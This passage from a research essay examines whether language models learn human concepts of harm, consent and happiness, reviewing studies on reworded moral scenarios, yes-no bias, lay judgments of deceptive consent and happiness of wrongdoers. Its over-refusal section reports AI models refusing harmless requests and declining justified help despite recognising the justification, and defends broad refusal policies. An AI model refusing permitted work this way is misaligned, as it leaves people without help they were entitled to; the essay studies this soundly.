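| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner / key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
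| Copying a classmate's answer sheet / notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |
| Closing an elevator before an elderly neighbour / mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

In the first scenario, changing one letter turns a humiliation into a shave. People's average rating rose by 3.42 points, to slightly better than neutral. GPT-4o-mini's rose by only 0.08 points and remained close to the lowest possible rating. The model responded to some changes, and its rating for copying notes moved further than people's. But its average rating stayed on the same side of zero in all 30 scenarios, while people's crossed zero in eight.

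The other models did somewhat better. One of them, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychological experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
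| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

Training on human responses made almost no difference, since CENTAUR's ratings moved only slightly more than those of the original Llama model.

### Misreading or misjudging

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the drop. If the two groups were equally large, about 187 people rated each version. Although individuals disagreed widely about the reworded scenarios, averages over that many people have a reliability of about 0.98, so a model's correlation with them could reach about 0.99. But ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale spanning only eight points, so few people may have given a rating close to the average of −1.35.

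The reworded scenarios also differ less from one another than the originals do, so errors of a given size lower the correlation more. But a rough calculation suggests that this alone would have reduced the models' scores only to between 0.87 and 0.95, so the models did miss changes that mattered to people.

It's less clear that the models misjudged harm. GPT-4o-mini may have taken "shave" for a misprint of "shame", since text from the internet contains many misprints and its training data may have included the original scenario from published research. The instructions included a warning that strange words were not errors, but several scenarios, including one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, were strange enough to make a misprint seem likely. The sample ratings may also have made familiar kinds of answer more likely. Schröder and colleagues could have distinguished misreading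 from misjudging by asking each model to describe what had happened. A model that described a shave and still rated it −3.8 would have a defective concept of harm, while one that described a humiliation would have misread the sentence.

They also ran no physical control, such as changing a "gold ring" to a "gilt ring" and asking what it was made of. Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues (2026) came closest to one in *Common Sense vs. Morality*. They gave ten small post-trained models 802 short stories that each contained an impossibility, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon. The models mentioned the impossibility in 2 to 26 percent of cases when they simply answered the question at the end of the story, and in 18 to 85 percent when told to point out contradictions. The largest Llama model went from 26 to 85 percent, so it often had the relevant fact and did not use it.

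Purkayastha and colleagues conclude that models put moral reasoning ahead of common sense. Their results don't establish this, because they tested no stories without a dilemma and told the models to answer briefly, which discourages remarks about the moon. But the experiment shows that small models overlook details unrelated to values. GPT-4o-mini's mistake about the beard could be another such oversight.

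No known study has repeated the rewording experiment with models from 2026. Some older evidence suggests that capable models make fewer of these mistakes. The AI company Imbue reworded ethical scenarios to make harmless acts seem bad and bad acts seem harmless. GPT-3 made mistakes on these scenarios, and larger models in the same series were even more confident in their wrong answers. GPT-4 later got most of them right. People often got them wrong too, because they misread the scenarios or had different cultural assumptions.

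The best recent evidence about small changes of wording comes from Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models, on pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. One pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. They scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting the probabilities of 14 disapproving ones. The better phrase scored at least 0.02 higher in 57 to 80 of the 80 moral pairs, depending on the model and the prompt.

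Even small base models usually respond when a word or two changes. But 0.02 is a low threshold, and "mocking" is an unpleasant word in almost any sentence. "Shave" is neutral, so a model can recognize the shave as harmless only by working out what the sentence describes.

### Wrong, rude and unwise

A model may also confuse wrongness with other kinds of badness. Liga and colleagues tested this with 107 pairs in which one act is better than the other by a standard other than morality, such as greeting the host of a party versus avoiding them. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories had rated these pairs as having little to do with morality. The models passed the 0.02 threshold on 80 to 107 of them, about the same proportion as for the moral pairs.

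Liga and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce these answers, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved. In each model, they picked out the ten heads that had seemed most specific to moral prompts in an earlier search. On average, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence. When the prompt left out the word "morally", their share was 10 percent smaller for the moral pairs.

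These models therefore seem to judge a theft and a rude remark with mostly the same mechanisms. This may not be a defect, since some psychologists think people do the same. The models also had information about which standard applied, and after five examples they identified it correctly for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts. In most of the eight models where Liga and colleagues could test it, removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only a few percent. Testing whether the models' concept of wrongness is too broad would require comparing how often models and people call rude or imprudent acts morally wrong.

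The study also compared moral pairs with descriptive ones, and the ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect in the moral pairs when the prompt included "morally". But the descriptive pairs contrast good and bad situations, such as two harvests, so the study compares judging conduct with judging how well things went, not harm with a category like bird.

### The facts that change a verdict

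A faithful concept of harm has to respond to the right facts, and to the right degree. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third made the victims members of the decision-maker's family.

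Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people in a smaller survey. The family version affected people most (12.2 points), followed by the vivid suffering (10.5) and the stated benefits (8.3). But the stated benefits affected the models most on average, and the family version affected them least.

Sauter and Schirmer also report that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to the same changes. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people on 60 percent of the original dilemmas, but across dilemmas its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.32 to 0.41. These correlations are hard to interpret because the survey covered just 20 dilemmas. If each dilemma had four versions and everyone answered all 20, about 33 people saw each version. Chance would then typically change the measured shift for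 a dilemma by about 12 percentage points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model would correlate poorly with data that noisy. The averages across dilemmas are more trustworthy.

People and models can also reach the same verdict while seeing different motives. In Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models' ratings of the doctor's character, averaged for each of the four versions of the story, correlated with people's at 0.75 or more. Here is how reporting the fraud, compared with keeping silent, changed the ratings on a six-point scale:

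| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor who reported the fraud, but they also suspected some malice and did not think the doctor was kinder. All five models rated the doctor as kinder. In four of them, higher malice ratings were also less closely tied to lower ratings of the doctor's character than they were in people.

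A tendency to assume good motives matters for thick concepts such as cruelty, which depend on why someone acted. A model with this tendency would agree with people about most whistleblowers but misjudge one who reports a colleague out of spite. Wu and Dreher's models had all been post-trained, so the tendency may come from training them to be gracious chatbots rather than from learning to predict text.

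People often give different reasons for the same verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators and models chose the moral principles behind their verdicts from a list. Overlap was the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The models' choices overlapped with people's only a little less than people's choices overlapped with one another's, but the leading models' choices were much more alike.

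Some of the apparent differences come from how researchers ask. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed a benchmark of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good answer should cover. Essays by three leading models covered 68 to 72 percent of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists instead, the lists covered 84 to 89 percent. Four much smaller models covered 53 to 58 percent in essays and 81 to 86 percent in lists.

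Even a model with three billion parameters can therefore name most of what philosophers consider relevant to a dilemma. The figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability, since a long list of general points will cover many specific ones, and another model judged the matches. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. Wentworth's later position likewise implies that models learn what people care about more reliably than they learn how people trade those things off against each other.

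### When the answer depends on the question

Researchers often test borderline cases with a single yes-or-no question, which works poorly for moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models amplify human biases in moral decisions. In one test, they asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Models often gave the same answer to both questions, and the wording changed their answers far more than it changes people's.

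Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the cause of this bias in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A "yes" can reflect the model's view of the action, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward whichever option is listed first. Huang separated these by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

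With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased toward the word "no" and toward the option printed last. The combined bias was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the usual test, but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were labelled A and B.

Huang describes the effect of wording on a model's answer with a simple formula:

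$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours the action, estimated from many numerical ratings, and $m$ is the size of the wording's effect. The sign in front of $m$ depends on which wording is used. The smaller $s$ is, the more abruptly the model switches from rejecting the action to endorsing it as $\theta$ rises. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.1. If the model clearly favours an action ($\theta=0.5$), it endorses the action 99.8 percent of the time with one wording and 98.2 percent with the other. If it neither favours nor rejects the action ($\theta=0$), the figures are 73 and 27 percent.

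The wording thus matters most on borderline cases, which show where a boundary lies. A researcher who asked only one version of the question would conclude that the undecided model clearly favored one answer. The same problem would presumably affect questions about whether bookends are furniture, but Huang tested only moral dilemmas.

Huang also used a better method, in which the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified the statements. The models chose one course of action in 97.5 percent of their answers, and a typical model's decisions correlated at 0.87 with its numerical ratings. The models' judgments of the dilemmas were therefore fairly stable, but yes-or-no questions distorted them.

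### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Refusals are also evidence about the boundary of harm. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the chatbots sometimes refuse harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest, a well-known test for over-refusal, includes the question "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A model that refused to answer would seem to have a concept of harm that depends on alarming words.

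Leading models rarely make that mistake now. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports current refusal rates on several tests, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real users:

| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless questions with alarming words | 0.4 to 2.8% |
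| OKTest and CoCoNot, two similar tests | At most 1.7% |
| FalseReject, newer harmless requests written to provoke refusals | 15.2 to 45.2% |
| Ordinary requests from users | 2.3 to 4.3% |
| Harmful requests | 59.7 to 98.4% |

The FalseReject figures show that models still refuse many harmless requests written to be difficult, but not how often this happens in normal use. Even the 2.3 to 4.3 percent refusal rate for ordinary requests may include justified refusals, because some of the users' prompts may have been harmful.

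A refusal depends on a policy as well as a concept of harm, and a sensible policy can refuse harmless requests. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask a certain question about a virus wants to hurt others. The other 999 requests are harmless, but a developer who knows this may still refuse all thousand if the possible damage is great enough. The FalseReject results therefore don't necessarily mean that the models' concept of harm is too broad. They differ in this way from the case of the image models that kept calling a badly distorted object a "blomwich" after people had stopped, where no such policy affected the answer.

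### Separating the concept from the policy

In some systems, a separate filter blocks some requests before they reach the model. *Door-in-the-Face* tested Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts, of which the filter blocked 794 and the model itself refused another 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless. On one hard set of harmless requests, the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters around a related model, Fable 5.1, are cautious and will block some harmless requests about cybersecurity. It reports that an earlier version of that model very rarely over-refused in other areas, not counting blocks by filters.

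Developers also set very different thresholds for refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of the harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42 percent, although the test included only 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1 percent of all requests, including the dangerous ones. These gaps are much more likely to reflect different policies than a much poorer understanding of harm in Opus 4.7.

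Cui and colleagues found similar evidence in a study of 32 models. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that these models ranked requests in much the same way but set different cut-offs for refusal, as the moral probes did with unfamiliar text. If the models had differed mainly in how well they could tell the two kinds of request apart, the better ones would have refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones.

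In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) describe Cui's result and report a clearer case of policy overriding judgment. They had a language model generate 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules. Some of the rules were just and properly applied, as a control. The rest were unjust, absurd, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Excluding the controls, 18 versions of current models declined to help 75.4 percent of the time, even though 57.5 percent of their answers engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 32.9 percent of those answers engaged with the reason and still withheld help. These models could often tell that breaking the rule might be justified, but a reader could not learn this from the fact that they refused.

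Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models can label nearly all harmful requests correctly when asked directly, in the same study where probes for harmfulness failed. Pattison and colleagues cite evidence that a model's assessment of harm and its tendency to refuse have separate internal representations.

Refusals could still show whether a boundary is sharp or gradual. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorted 300 requests into five levels of harm and sent them to four models. The models refused 0.3 percent of the requests at the middle level, "borderline", and 57 percent of those at the next level, "likely harmful". Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused between 40 and 60 percent of the time, and concludes that models move abruptly from helping to refusing.

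The design made that last result almost inevitable. Each request came in three wordings, so a model could normally refuse it 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the time, and none of these figures lies between 40 and 60. Each model gave mixed responses to between 18 and 75 of the 300 requests, so the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers is not completely sharp. Gondil also had the models rate how harmful each request was, separately from answering it. If people rated the same requests, comparing the two sets of ratings would test the models' concept of harm independently of their refusal policy.

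## Borderline cases of consent and happiness

Comparing a model's harm ratings with human ratings tests its concept of harm only if the human ratings are the right standard. That is harder to assume for consent and happiness, because ordinary speakers seem to draw the boundaries of these concepts differently from theorists. A model trained on court opinions, philosophy, psychology and everyday talk could follow any of these sources, and its answer to the same case would depend on which one it followed.

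### Agreement won by a lie

On the standard account in law and ethics, people consent only if they agree knowingly, competently and freely. A lie about something that matters to their decision therefore invalidates consent, just as a threat does. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree. In one of her scenarios, Marvin would refuse elective ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that the insurance won't cover it but says that it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. Participants rated whether he had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). In the other scenarios, too, someone lies about the one thing that would have made the other person refuse.

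| What the lie was about | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance cover for surgery | 97 | 67 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |
| What the police were searching for | 58 | 82 |
| A sexual partner's marital status | 100 | 77 |
| A sexual partner's HIV status | 52 | 49 |

Participants rated the lie about marital status 85 out of 100 for wrongness but still thought that the deceived person had consented. A nationally representative sample gave similar answers to the first five scenarios.

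Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Marvin's ratings averaged 67, with a standard deviation of about 40. The standard deviation would have been 47 if everyone had answered either 0 or 100 with the same average. Many participants therefore held firm and opposite views, and a model that always answered 67 would describe few of them.

Sommers tested whether participants meant only that the person had said yes. In this study, 111 people read about a woman who agreed to sex either because a man lied about being married or because he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. In a pilot test, people had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, although the woman said yes in both versions.

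Another experiment tested whether agreement obtained by deception makes a moral difference. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon could fix a bunion during the same operation. In one version, she refuses because her insurance won't pay, and he fixes it anyway. In the other, he lies about the insurance and she agrees. Consent ratings averaged 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, and participants thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating.

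But 42 is well below Marvin's 67, even though both doctors told the same lie. The difference may come from the wording, since Sophia's story ends with the statement that the surgeon operated knowing she would have to pay. Participants also learned that battery means intentionally touching someone without their authorization, and then voted as jurors. Sixty percent of those who had read about the lie voted for battery, not far below the 69 percent of those who had read about the refusal. So people who see some consent in a case may still call the touching unauthorized. A researcher who asks a model one of these questions has to score its answer against people's answers to the same question.

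### Lies about the thing itself

Ordinary people do think that some lies invalidate consent. When a man got a woman to agree to sex by posing as her partner, the average consent rating was only 26. One explanation is that people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married. Another is that the partner's identity is essential to the act, whereas his marital status is incidental.

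These explanations are hard to separate, because the essential features of an act are usually also the ones people care about most. Sommers found cases where the two kinds of feature differ. Brett volunteers to be examined in front of a class of medical students and cares only about being useful. In one version, the professor falsely tells him the students will learn something new. In the other, the professor says the examination will be of Brett's abdomen, then examines his ears. Participants recognized that the first lie mattered more to Brett, but thought the second undermined his consent more. They responded the same way to stories about a tattoo and a purchase. Across the 604 participants, the difference in consent ratings was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

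Ordinary speakers therefore seem to have a fixed idea of what a person must know to consent, regardless of what that person cares about. Sommers considers this a serious defect, since the point of consent is to let people decide for themselves what matters. This fixed idea also resembles an old legal distinction between fraud about the act itself, which voids consent, and fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it, which does not. Critics object that the distinction depends on how one describes the act. Marvin got what he agreed to if the act is described as "surgery", but not if it is described as "surgery that his insurance covers".

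The cases differ in how much they reveal about which concept a model has learned:

| Case | If saying yes is enough | On the standard theory | Average rating by ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about marital status | Consent | No consent | 76 |
| Threat to reveal a secret | Consent | No consent | 31 |
| Posing as someone's partner | Consent | No consent | 26 |
| Operating after a refusal | No consent | No consent | 8 |

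Ordinary judgment and the standard theory differ only in the first row, so a model could score high on a test made up of threats, impersonations and refusals whichever of the two it follows.

### Models as mock jurors

In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel used language models in place of human participants in three experiments on legal judgment, one of them about consent. He ran each trial in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust its answer to one version of a story to fit another. The models repeated the pattern Sommers had found, judging that less essential lies made more difference to the deceived person but that lies about the essence of a transaction did more damage to consent.

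These models were not simply applying the standard theory, on which a lie undermines consent more when it matters more to the decision. It is less clear that they learned the pattern from ordinary speakers. Lawyers distinguish fraud about the act from fraud about the reasons for it, so a model could have learned the pattern from legal writing. It could also have learned it from Sommers's article, which has been public since 2020 and includes the full scenarios in an appendix. Arbel's method calls for scenarios that are unlikely to be in the training data, but a model trained on text about the finding might still apply it to new scenarios.

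Arbel's other two experiments are better evidence that models can follow lay judgment over textbooks. In judging negligence, the models gave more weight to what people usually do than to costs and benefits, which textbooks put first. They also rated hidden fees in contracts as more enforceable than fair, which put them closer to ordinary consumers than to elite lawyers. Marvin's surgery would be a sharper test for consent. Under medical law, a patient deceived in this way has not consented, and most lay people disagree, so the level of a model's rating would be informative even without a comparison between two lies.

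However, models may get the size of effects wrong. Arbel found that they identify which factors matter to people better than how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and shrinking others. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion from eight experiments, including one on consent, with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. Agreement with people varied across experiments. Even where it was high, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less than people's did.

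Their experiment on lying shows how this happens. In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has just been killed. In one version the doctor wants to deceive her because he can't be bothered to comfort her, and in another because he wants her last hour to be peaceful. People and models said whether the lie would be forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Across nine such cases, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96. But in six of the nine it gave the same answer every time, while between 10 and 40 percent of people didn't give the expected answer. A model that behaved this way on Marvin's case would give the same verdict every time on a question that divides people. It would then represent the ordinary concept poorly, even if its verdict matched the majority's.

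GPT-4 was also less tolerant of lying than people were, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have deliberately steered it that way. All four models had been through post-training, and Arbel's presumably had too. If a chatbot denied that Marvin had consented, it might have learned this from legal theory, or it might have learned in post-training to disapprove of deception.

### Cheerful poisoners

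Psychologists who study happiness define it as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and satisfaction with one's life. On this definition, a cruel person can be as happy as a kind one. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the ordinary concept allows this too. One of their characters, Sarah, is a nurse at a children's hospital who feels good almost every day, hardly ever feels sad and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives the sick children vitamins, and in the other she poisons them.

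Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sarah, or one of two other characters, "is happy". The researchers counted only participants who accepted that the character had the feelings described. Ratings averaged 6.3 for the morally good characters and 5.4 for the bad ones. When the same people read both versions and could see that only the morality differed, the averages were 6.5 and 5.6.

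One explanation is that people can't quite believe that a poisoner feels good. In a test of this explanation, some participants rated whether a character "feels good" and others rated whether the character "is happy". Ratings of "feels good" were almost the same for moral characters (6.60) and immoral ones (6.57), but ratings of "is happy" were lower for immoral characters (5.87) than for moral ones (6.59).

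Their most direct test compared moral differences with other differences between lives, such as being rich or poor. Half the participants learned nothing about the characters' feelings, and the other half learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied with their lives:

| How the lives differed | Feelings not described (good life, bad life) | Good feelings described (good life, bad life) |
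|---|---|---|
| Morally, such as caring for or harming sick children | 4.7, 2.2 | 6.3, 4.9 |
| In other ways, such as wealth or poverty | 5.8, 2.6 | 6.5, 6.2 |

Poverty lowers the ratings because people assume that the poor feel worse, so the effect nearly disappears once they know that the person feels fine. Immorality still left a gap of 1.4 points when people knew this, so assumptions about feelings do not fully explain its effect. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral value is one of the criteria for happiness in its ordinary sense.

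A simple version of this view cannot explain another finding by Phillips and colleagues. Participants rated a white supremacist who devoted his life to terrorism as happier (5.7) than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.2), although they considered the terrorist's life much worse. The researchers suggest that the relevant value may be something like living a meaningful life rather than simply behaving well.

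### Wicked or unwell

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in the draft paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, reanalysed the first of these experiments and reached a different conclusion. They point out that even the bad characters scored about 5.5, well above the middle of the scale, so most people evidently think bad people can be happy. Among the participants who read both versions, 67 percent gave the good and bad characters exactly the same rating, so the whole difference between the averages came from a minority.

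The size of that minority depended on the story. About 80 percent of participants rated the poisoner and the kind nurse equally happy, but only about 60 percent gave equal ratings when the bad character was a janitor who stole from students to buy alcohol, and half when he was a man who abused a child. Participants who rated the bad characters lower often explained that the janitor was an alcoholic or that the abuser was sick and deceiving himself. These participants may have a purely psychological concept of happiness and doubt that the character's mind is as untroubled as described.

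Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories in which the wrongdoer's community approved of the wrongdoing, so that it would be less likely to suggest a disturbed mind. One story compared a slaveholder in the American South of the early 1800s with a doctor of the same time and place. The other compared a warrior who tortured captives with a trader who showed mercy. All four men were cheerful, had close families and slept well. The 164 participants judged the slaveholder and the warrior far less moral, but only slightly less happy. About four in five rated the good and bad men equally happy. When asked directly, about the same proportion said that when they call someone happy, they mean only that the person has a positive state of mind.

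The new stories are not perfectly matched. The slaveholder "takes great pleasure in everyday activities", while the doctor only "takes pleasure in many everyday activities". If participants noticed, this difference would have raised the slaveholder's rating and hidden some of the effect of morality. The terrorist is also awkward for Kneer and Haybron, since we would expect people to think he is more disturbed than a shallow liar, and therefore less happy. They could reply that a fanatic surrounded by fellow believers may have an untroubled mind.

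The original finding that morality doesn't affect whether people think a character "feels good" doesn't settle the matter either, because people may think that someone can feel good from day to day and still be deeply troubled. It would be better to ask whether the character is emotionally healthy. If immorality lowered ratings of emotional health as much as ratings of happiness, Kneer and Haybron's explanation would be much better supported.

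The experiments support a more modest conclusion, that most people do not judge a contented person less happy for leading a bad life. Somewhere between a fifth and a third do, either because their concept of happiness includes morality or because they infer hidden distress. An average rating does not show this division, just as it did not in the case of the surgeon's incision.

### The same stories for a model

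Giving these stories to a language model would help to show which concept of happiness it has learned. Its rating of the wicked but contented character, compared with that of the good one, could point in several directions:

| Rating of the wicked character | What it matches best |
|---|---|
| The same every time | The psychologists' definition, and most ordinary speakers |
| Slightly lower every time | The human average, but few individuals |
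| Usually the same, sometimes much lower | The range of views among ordinary speakers |
| In the unhappy half of the scale every time | Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition, who hold that happiness requires virtue |

The first result would not show whether the model had learned from psychologists or from ordinary speech, because the two mostly agree on this question. The last result would need a further check, since a chatbot might refuse to call a poisoner happy because its developers had trained it not to sound approving of murder. Asking whether she feels good would help detect this, since people's answers to that question hardly depend on morality. It would be better still to test a base model, for instance by measuring the probability it assigns to "happy" and "unhappy" as descriptions of each character.

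There is some reason to expect moral judgments to affect whether models call someone happy more than they affect whether people do. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, saying that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82 percent of people say that he did so intentionally. When it helps, only 23 percent do. Almeida and colleagues gave both versions to four models, and three of them, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, called the harm intentional and the help unintentional every time. These models had learned that morality influences a seemingly descriptive concept, but they applied without exception what is only a strong tendency in people. If they did the same with happiness, they might never call Sarah happy, even though only a minority of people are reluctant to.

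### What experts write and what they do

Phillips and colleagues recruited many psychologists and philosophers for their first experiment, including 129 experts in happiness research. These experts lowered their happiness ratings for wicked characters about as much as other participants did, although their field's definition of happiness gives no reason to do so. Experts can therefore use a word differently from how their theory defines it.

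American courts have long repeated that fraud destroys consent, but they don't always rule that way. In 1888 a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama with a false promise of work as a governess. Two years later, a New York court considered the case of a young man lured onto a ship to Mexico with a false promise of 35 American dollars a month, for a job that really paid one Mexican dollar, and called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Legal texts used to train a model would contain both the principle and many rulings that depart from it.

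A claim that a model has learned consent or happiness faithfully is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the target is ordinary speakers' verdicts, experts' verdicts or the experts' stated theory. All three targets concern what people say, so this choice is separate from the distinction between what people call harm and what harm is. Even "ordinary speakers" may be too vague. Sommers found no consistent demographic differences in judgments of consent, but according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), scholars have argued for decades that judgments of what is legally reasonable may vary by demographic group.

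Physical categories can also have several targets. Botanists classify tomatoes as fruit, for example, while cooks treat them as vegetables. But if Putnam is right that ordinary speakers rely on experts about gold, the experts' verdict counts even by ordinary speakers' own standards. With consent, experts sometimes defer to ordinary speakers instead. When the jury at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent, the judge told the jurors to decide its meaning for themselves.

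Training text may over-represent the theorists, because judges and philosophers state explicitly that fraud destroys consent, whereas someone who thinks that Marvin consented has little reason to write it down. This is only a hypothesis, and Arbel's results count against it, at least for negligence and contracts. Almeida and colleagues mention the related possibility that models have learned to recognize trustworthy sources and so resemble experts more than ordinary people, but they did not test it. It is also plausible that training text under-represents the theorists, because stories and everyday conversation contain many cases in which people treat an agreement as binding or call someone happy without defining consent or happiness.

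One could test the hypothesis by presenting Marvin's case to a base model in different settings, such as a medical ethics textbook, a court opinion and an online forum, and comparing the verdicts it predicts. If it predicted "no consent" in the textbook and a divided response in the forum, it would have learned both concepts and who uses which. If it predicted the textbook's answer everywhere, it would have learned only the theorists' concept.

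The concept developers should want depends on what the system is for. A model that a lawyer uses to predict how jurors will see Marvin's case needs the ordinary concept of consent. A system that asks patients to agree to treatment needs a stricter one, because under the ordinary concept it could lie to them about the bill and still count their agreement as consent.

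## What predicts how well a concept is learned

It would help developers to know beforehand which concepts a model is likely to learn badly. Evaluative concepts may be among them. But evaluative concepts also tend to be abstract, disputed and dependent on context, and any of these properties could explain why a model does worse on "cruel" than on "cup". Models also differ in size, training text and post-training, and most experiments vary several of these factors at once.

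### Concreteness

A concrete word refers to something one can perceive, such as a table, and an abstract word to something one can't, such as justice. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this difference contributes to the match between human and model word similarities. The study used 40 German nouns with related meanings, including the words for body, face and figure. These make 9,880 possible sets of three, and 40 people picked the odd one out in 247 sets each, so only one person judged each set. Two words counted as similar if people tended to pick the third word as the odd one out when the two appeared together.

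The researchers compared these similarities with those between the words' input embeddings in five older German models. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.51 for two sets of static word vectors (word2vec and fastText), 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of BERT, and 0.14 for GPT-2. They then removed concreteness from the embeddings. A ridge regression predicted each word's embedding $e_i$ from its concreteness rating $c_i$, and the researchers kept only what the prediction missed:

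$$e_i' = e_i - \hat e(c_i)$$

Removing concreteness reduced the match with people by 20.6 percent on average. The largest fall was 26 percent, for word2vec, whose correlation dropped from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling made a significant difference only for some models, and always less than 7.6 percent. Removing valence also had a smaller effect than removing concreteness.

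People and these models agree partly because both separate concrete words from abstract ones. That doesn't mean the models learned concrete words better, since even a model that had learned every abstract noun perfectly could match people less closely once researchers removed a distinction that both make. Iaia and colleagues also took their nouns from the group of related words in which concreteness varied most, so concreteness had a better chance than valence of affecting the match.

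Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models which of two everyday objects is more like a third, collecting 35,000 answers from each, and used each model's answers to arrange 128 objects in a 30-dimensional space. They then rotated and rescaled each arrangement to fit one based on people's odd-one-out choices, and used the $R^2$ of that fit as the model's score.

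Models placed an object closer to its position in the human arrangement if people considered it more concrete or more typical of its category, and further away if its name had several meanings. All 128 objects were concrete, so the concreteness result only compares concrete objects with very concrete ones. It still agrees with the finding that most models' descriptions of concrete words are closer to people's than their descriptions of abstract words are.

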